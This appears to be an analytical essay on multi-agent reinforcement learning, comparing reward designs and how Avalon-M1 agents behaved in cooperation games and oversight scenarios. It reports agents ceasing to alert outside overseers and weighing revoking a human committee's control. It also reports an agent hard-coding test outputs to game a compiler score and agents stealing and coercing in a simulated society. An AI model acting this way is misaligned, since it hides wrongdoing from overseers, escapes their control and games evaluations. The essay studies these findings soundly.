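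This led to higher accuracy than either of two simpler rewards for the searcher that Park and colleagues tried with Qwen3-8B. One rewarded a correct final answer, and the other rewarded finding sufficient evidence, regardless of what the generator did with it. With the final-answer reward, the searcher improved more slowly. With the evidence reward, it improved quickly, but the generator barely got better at using the evidence. The full method averaged 47.2 on seven question-answering sets, while the best competing systems, a single agent and another team, averaged 45.6.

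Similarly, when Gandhi and colleagues rewarded subagents for the top-level result of a crafting task, the team solved fewer tasks. In both cases, it was still hard to work out which role had earned the reward, even though the roles shared weights.

Park and colleagues also changed a role's partner without changing its job. When they gave their generator the documents that two competing systems had found, it answered more accurately than those systems did. So at least some of the skill it had learned in using evidence didn't depend on the searcher it had trained with. Zhao and colleagues couldn't have detected such a skill with their swap.

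### What accuracy can say about a learned objective

Comparing accuracy can show how much sharing weights helps or hurts on a given task, as long as the reward, the number of updates and the normalisation stay the same.

Task scores are weak evidence of what the models are trying to achieve, since a subagent pursuing only its own subtask may score the same as one pursuing the team's goal. These studies found no consistent lead for shared weights. If a team-level objective helped a little on these tasks, such a lead would have been some evidence for that objective, though pooled training data could also have produced it.

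Accuracy can even improve when the reward depends less on the team's result. Park and colleagues' best system sometimes gives one role full reward when the team has failed. A model trained this way might have less incentive to get the final answer right than one trained on a shared outcome reward, yet it answers more questions correctly.

Measures of how smoothly a team works have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues report that their coding and mathematics teams needed fewer turns to finish as training went on, and describe this as direct evidence of tighter alignment between the roles. But a coding episode ends when the program passes the tester's tests, so the team could also finish sooner if the tester wrote easier ones.

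The tester's work could show its objective more directly. If its reward depends only on whether a correct program passes its tests, an easy test earns as much as a hard one. A tester with a team-level objective would still write tests that expose the coder's mistakes. An experimenter could give both kinds of tester programs with known bugs and count the bugs their tests catch. Zhao and colleagues' appendix also lists a score for catching planted bugs, which the experimenter would have to remove from training. A shared model might catch more bugs simply because it has also trained as a coder and has learned where programs tend to break. To separate this knowledge from the tester's objective, the experimenter could also ask both testers for the hardest tests they can write. If they do equally well when asked, but the shared model catches more bugs when not asked, the difference is unlikely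 to come from skill.

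## How Avalon-M1 behaved outside its training tasks

Zarov and colleagues looked for a learned objective more directly by putting Avalon-M1, whose agents share both weights and reward, in eight situations that its training had not covered. Five were games about cooperation. In the other three, agents came across something that a human overseer ought to know about. They tested checkpoints saved during the 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the earliest from step 50, so the results show how behaviour changed during most of training but not how it differed from the model's behaviour before training.

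### Games about cooperation

In a public goods game, each player receives some tokens and privately decides how many to put into a common pot. The pot is then multiplied by a fixed factor and split equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each and the pot grows by 60%. If everyone gives everything, each player ends up with 16. If one player gives nothing while the others give everything, the pot grows from 30 to 48, so that player ends up with 22 and the others with 12. Each token contributed returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gave it.

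Avalon-M1's players gave 49% of their tokens at step 50, 81% at step 100 and 31% at step 150. Contributions stayed between 31% and 47% through step 180, then rose to 50–53%. The apparent effect of training therefore depends on the starting point, since contributions fell a lot between steps 100 and 200 but did not change significantly between steps 50 and 200.

Players began generously at every checkpoint, but from step 150 onward, 71% of runs ended with a round in which nobody gave anything, compared with 23% at step 100. Models without this training behave similarly. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes ten-round games with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and ChatGPT 4.0, in which cooperation began at about 40% to 60% and then declined, faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) notes that such declines are common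 in repeated public goods games, because contributors tend to give less after seeing free-riders earn more.

Zarov and colleagues also ran a version in which players could punish one another, and contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. This is weak evidence of concern for the group, because even a player that cares only about its own tokens has a reason to contribute if it expects to be punished for free-riding.

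In the stag hunt, eight players choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare, and they play three rounds. A hare pays 4 tokens for certain. The stag pays more, but only if at least six players choose it. Unlike in the public goods game, nobody gains by leaving the others to cooperate. If enough others hunt the stag, joining them is best for both the player and the group, but there is a risk that too few will.

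The share of players choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% over training, and the average number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three. If each player independently chose the stag 56% of the time, at least six of the eight would do so in about 24% of rounds, or 0.71 rounds out of three. The groups succeeded about twice as often as that, so players in the same group must have tended to make the same choice. Some of the decline may therefore come from groups that failed once and then gave up. In the reasoning that Zarov and colleagues quote from step 180, two agents lean towards the hare because only four players had chosen the stag in the previous round.

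The agents' reasoning also became more cautious. The share of agents that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% at step 50 to between 96% and 100% from step 150 onward. Openly self-interested language did not increase. Agents also wrote about 1,100 words before choosing, up from 700, but they coordinated less.

Training may have taught this caution directly. Some of Avalon-M1's training tasks involved trading over a long period, and for these Zarov and colleagues replaced their usual objective with one meant to make agents more risk-averse. Under this objective, a coin flip that either doubles or halves an agent's money is worth about as much as a guaranteed gain of 6%, even though the flip gains 25% on average. An agent that learned to avoid ruin in markets might also prefer a guaranteed hare, without caring any less about the other players. The researchers did not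 test this explanation.

Agents' behavior in a fishing game barely changed across checkpoints. In the game, agents request fish from a shared stock, which can collapse if they take too much. At every checkpoint they requested between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota, and the stock never collapsed. But the game gives agents the quota, so they could get this result just by following it.

The contest between groups divides eight agents into teams. Each agent can keep its tokens, give them to its own team, put them in a pool that benefits all eight agents, or spend them against the other team. At step 50, agents spent 56% of their tokens against the other team. This fell to about 2% at steps 150 to 165, then rose to 10–12% at steps 180 to 200. Meanwhile, the share they kept rose from 20% to 47–58%. By subtraction, they gave their own team about a quarter of their tokens at step 50 and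 roughly 30–50% later. They never put more than 1% in the pool for all eight.

In the self-sacrifice scenario, eight crew members are trapped underwater without enough breathing gas to last until rescue. If two leave in time, the other six can survive, but the two who leave will almost certainly die. If too few leave, the gas runs out for everyone. An agent that valued only its own survival would therefore wait for others to leave.

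In all 270 runs through step 190, enough agents left in time. They also became better at stopping once two had left, and unnecessary deaths fell from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200. The crews sometimes held lotteries, and the agents drawn complied 61% of the time at step 50, 77% at step 170 and 68% at step 200.

At step 200, two of the 30 runs ended in disaster. In both, the crew drew lots, most of the agents picked declined to go, and nobody volunteered in their place. In one, an agent named Dale was picked on the first day and offered to leave if the group thought it should, but it was still aboard when the gas ran out on day seven. Two failures are too few to establish a trend, but they show that agents willing in principle to sacrifice themselves can still wait for someone else to decide.

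### Refusing to take part and telling a human

Zarov and colleagues modelled the oversight scenarios on the July 2026 incident in which isolated OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face and none alerted a human. They ran each scenario 30 times at each of ten checkpoints.

In the takeover scenario, eight agents can revoke a human committee's control over them, petition the committee, or file a concern with an independent inspector-general. In the whistleblowing scenario, engineers face pressure to sign a doctored safety report for a product with a known fire risk, and they can report the matter to a regulator. In the cyberattack scenario, agents have an evaluation task they cannot solve, and other agents, whom the researchers set up as confederates, press them to join an attack on a simulated model-hosting service. The agents under pressure can use a formal stop tool or alert the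 team running the evaluation.

The agents almost always refused to take the harmful action, but they were much less consistent about reporting. None of the 2,400 agents in the takeover scenario revoked the committee's control, although between 88% and 98% considered it in their reasoning. At least 99% of engineers refused to sign the safety report at every checkpoint, and no agent joined the cyberattack.

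| Who reported | Step 50 | Steps 165–170 | Step 190 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover: runs with a concern filed | 100% | at most 7% | at most 7% | at most 7% |
| Whistleblowing: engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% | 68% | 53% |
| Cyberattack: runs with a report to the evaluation team | 77% | 0–3% | 0% | 0% |

The takeover and cyberattack figures count a run if even one agent reported, while the whistleblowing figure counts individual engineers, so the difference between the scenarios is even larger than it looks. If eight agents decide independently, a 7% reporting rate per run means each agent reports less than 1% of the time.

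In the takeover scenario, reporting had already collapsed by step 100. In the cyberattack scenario, it fell to 20% at step 100 and to almost nothing by step 150. From step 186, the researchers had to use a different checkpoint for the confederates, which slightly changed the pressure on the agents, but reporting had stopped well before then. Reporting in the whistleblowing scenario recovered, and its change from step 50 to step 200 was not statistically significant.

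For the most part, agents still recognised the problem when they stopped reporting it. Through step 180, between 97% and 100% of cyberattack runs contained reasoning about alerting the evaluation team. At step 200 this fell to 70%, so some groups may no longer have considered it by then. Zarov and colleagues call the overall pattern "organisational insularity". They hypothesise that it arose because training never rewarded agents for reporting to anyone outside the organisation, but they say their experiments do not isolate this cause.

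The lack of a reward for reporting to outside authorities doesn't fully explain why such reporting fell. If training gave agents no outside authority to write to, it could not directly have made them less likely to write to one. Reporting would have had to fall as a side effect of something else they learned, such as taking problems to teammates or, because each training run had a time limit, spending as little time as possible away from the task. A specialist with its own weights would have learned the same lessons if it trained in the same organisation, so this explanation doesn't depend on shared weights.

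Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding external reports. If reporting then increases, that will show that training can encourage reporting, but not that the missing reward caused the original decline. They also mention other possible influences. People often fail to act when they expect a bystander to do so. Earlier research also found that single AI agents reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex or they had other options, so the decline may not require a team.

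### Three ways to explain the results

A collective reward may have taught the model a general concern for whatever group it belongs to, but the evidence is mixed. Such a model should give more to the common pot, put tokens in the pool for all eight players, and warn people about dangers. Avalon-M1 gave about as much to the pot at step 200 as at step 50, put almost nothing in the larger pool, and reported less in two scenarios. Better evidence for general concern is that agents spent less on harming the other team and the underwater crew had fewer unnecessary deaths. But agents kept at least half the tokens they stopped spending against the other team, and crews may have avoided deaths by keeping better count of who had left rather than by caring more about one another.

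The model might instead have learned loyalty to the team it is working with. This would explain why agents stopped reporting to outsiders while becoming more helpful to colleagues. During training, the share of team runs in which a specialist's reasoning included a plan or offer to help a teammate rose from 10% to about 60%. In one late run, a specialist on a sports-betting task found that a shared model was missing, asked the teammate building it for an update, and offered to help. Agents also gave a growing share of their tokens to their own team in the contest between groups. The contest can't explain this growth because it was the same at every checkpoint, though competition can encourage cooperation. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that combining competition with repeated play was particularly effective.

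Team loyalty fits the other results less well. We might expect a loyal team to treat its rivals worse, or at least no better, but Avalon-M1's agents became less hostile. They also resisted pressure from their peers to join the cyberattack, and the engineers' reports to the regulator recovered. Players in the games have separate payoffs, so they aren't the kind of team that the model trained in. If that explains the results, the loyalty extends only to groups with a common task and reward, which makes it hard to distinguish from a habit of doing what earned reward in training.

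The third possibility is that Avalon-M1 learned habits that were rewarded within training episodes. This is the closest to Zarov and colleagues' conclusion that cooperation lasted where it was enforced or rewarded within an episode. It fits the results from the punishment version of the public goods game, the increase in help between teammates, and the decline in reporting. It also explains why agents could become more helpful at work without becoming more generous elsewhere.

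Even so, this explanation does not easily account for several results. Contributions rose sharply before they collapsed, and whistleblowing recovered late in training, although neither was ever directly rewarded in training. In the stag hunt, cooperation benefited players within the episode if enough of them joined in, but it still declined. Keeping tokens from teammates would also be an odd habit to learn from a reward that all agents share. The explanation predicts very little if each result requires a different habit, such as caution in markets or attention to one's own task.

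The refusals also need a separate explanation, because cheating sometimes raised scores in training. In one environment, agents had to build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One agent instead stored the expected outputs of the test programs in a table and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. The researchers fixed many such loopholes. Still, if the model had learned to do whatever raises the score, some agents might have joined the cyberattack. Their refusals probably came from the base model or from the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and later training didn't remove them.

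Of the three explanations, habits from training fit the broadest range of results, and general concern for the group fits the fewest. But training a language model to reason may reduce cooperation even if the model never works in a team. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less and enforced norms less in economic games, and that groups with more of them earned less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result for public goods games and associates failed cooperation with self-interested optimisation. Avalon-M1 similarly deliberated longer and coordinated less well in the stag hunt, although its reasoning didn't become more openly self-interested.

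Zarov and colleagues had no matched single-agent training run, so they can't rule this out. They did compare Avalon-M1's performance with that of Nemotron 3 Super, which has the same base model but different training. Running Nemotron through the same games and oversight scenarios would be a useful but imperfect check.

### Do models cooperate more with copies of themselves?

The players in Avalon-M1's games were copies of one another, so the results can't show whether they would have treated a different model differently. The stag hunt results count against the idea that copies will coordinate because each expects the others to decide as it does. In the reasoning that Zarov and colleagues quote, agents treat the other players' choices as uncertain and never argue that a copy would probably choose as they do, though they may not have known that the others were copies.

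*The AI in the Mirror* tested whether models play differently when told that they are playing against themselves. Models played a repeated public goods game under one of two prompts, which described the opponent as either "another AI agent" or the model itself. The second prompt could be false, for example by telling GPT-4o that its opponent was GPT-4o when it wasn't. Contributions differed measurably between the two prompts, so what a model is told about the other player can change its behaviour even when the weights stay the same.

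Models can form that belief on very little evidence. Kundu and colleagues told models how similar their partner was in a Prisoner's Dilemma. When the prompt instead said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated, though they almost always defected when it didn't mention similarity. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on random noise. When models judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning, they systematically rated it as highly similar to their own. So a model might treat a different model as a copy of itself, in which case sharing weights would make little difference to how it behaves.

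Kundu and colleagues also found that similarity had much less effect in a game with more than two players, which is consistent with their weaker guarantee for larger teams.

Experiments that mix different models are also hard to interpret because some models cooperate far more than others. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found a 48-fold difference in how often they cooperated. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models did so between 1.5% and 6.3%. The developer explained more of the variation than the model's size or reasoning ability did. If a model cooperates less after one of these small models replaces its copy, it may simply be responding to a partner that keeps defecting.

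A simulation by the company Emergence AI had this problem. *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI* (Donmez, 2026) reports that the company created five virtual worlds with ten agents each. In four of them, every agent ran on the same model, and the fifth used a mix of models. All five worlds had the same roles, tools and starting conditions.

The world with only Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents had no recorded crimes, and all ten agents survived. In the mixed world, Claude agents stole from and coerced others. This directly compares identical and different partners, but it doesn't show that Claude agents cooperated because they were copies. Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days in a world of their own, and Grok 4.1 Fast agents committed 183 in about four days before their society collapsed. Claude agents in the mixed world may have been retaliating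 against such partners or imitating them. The company also ran only one world of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

The same results show that copies don't necessarily cooperate. The worlds where all ten agents ran on Gemini, or all ten on Grok, were violent. The GPT-5-mini agents committed just two crimes, but all died within a week because they failed to do what survival required. How well a group of copies gets on seems to depend heavily on the model.

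*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites research in which cooperation sustained by repeated play weakened when the players were different models. To test whether being the same model matters in itself, an experimenter would need to replace a copy with a different model that cooperates about as often and responds to defection in the same way. If the remaining players then cooperated less, the change of model would be a more plausible cause than the new partner's behavior.
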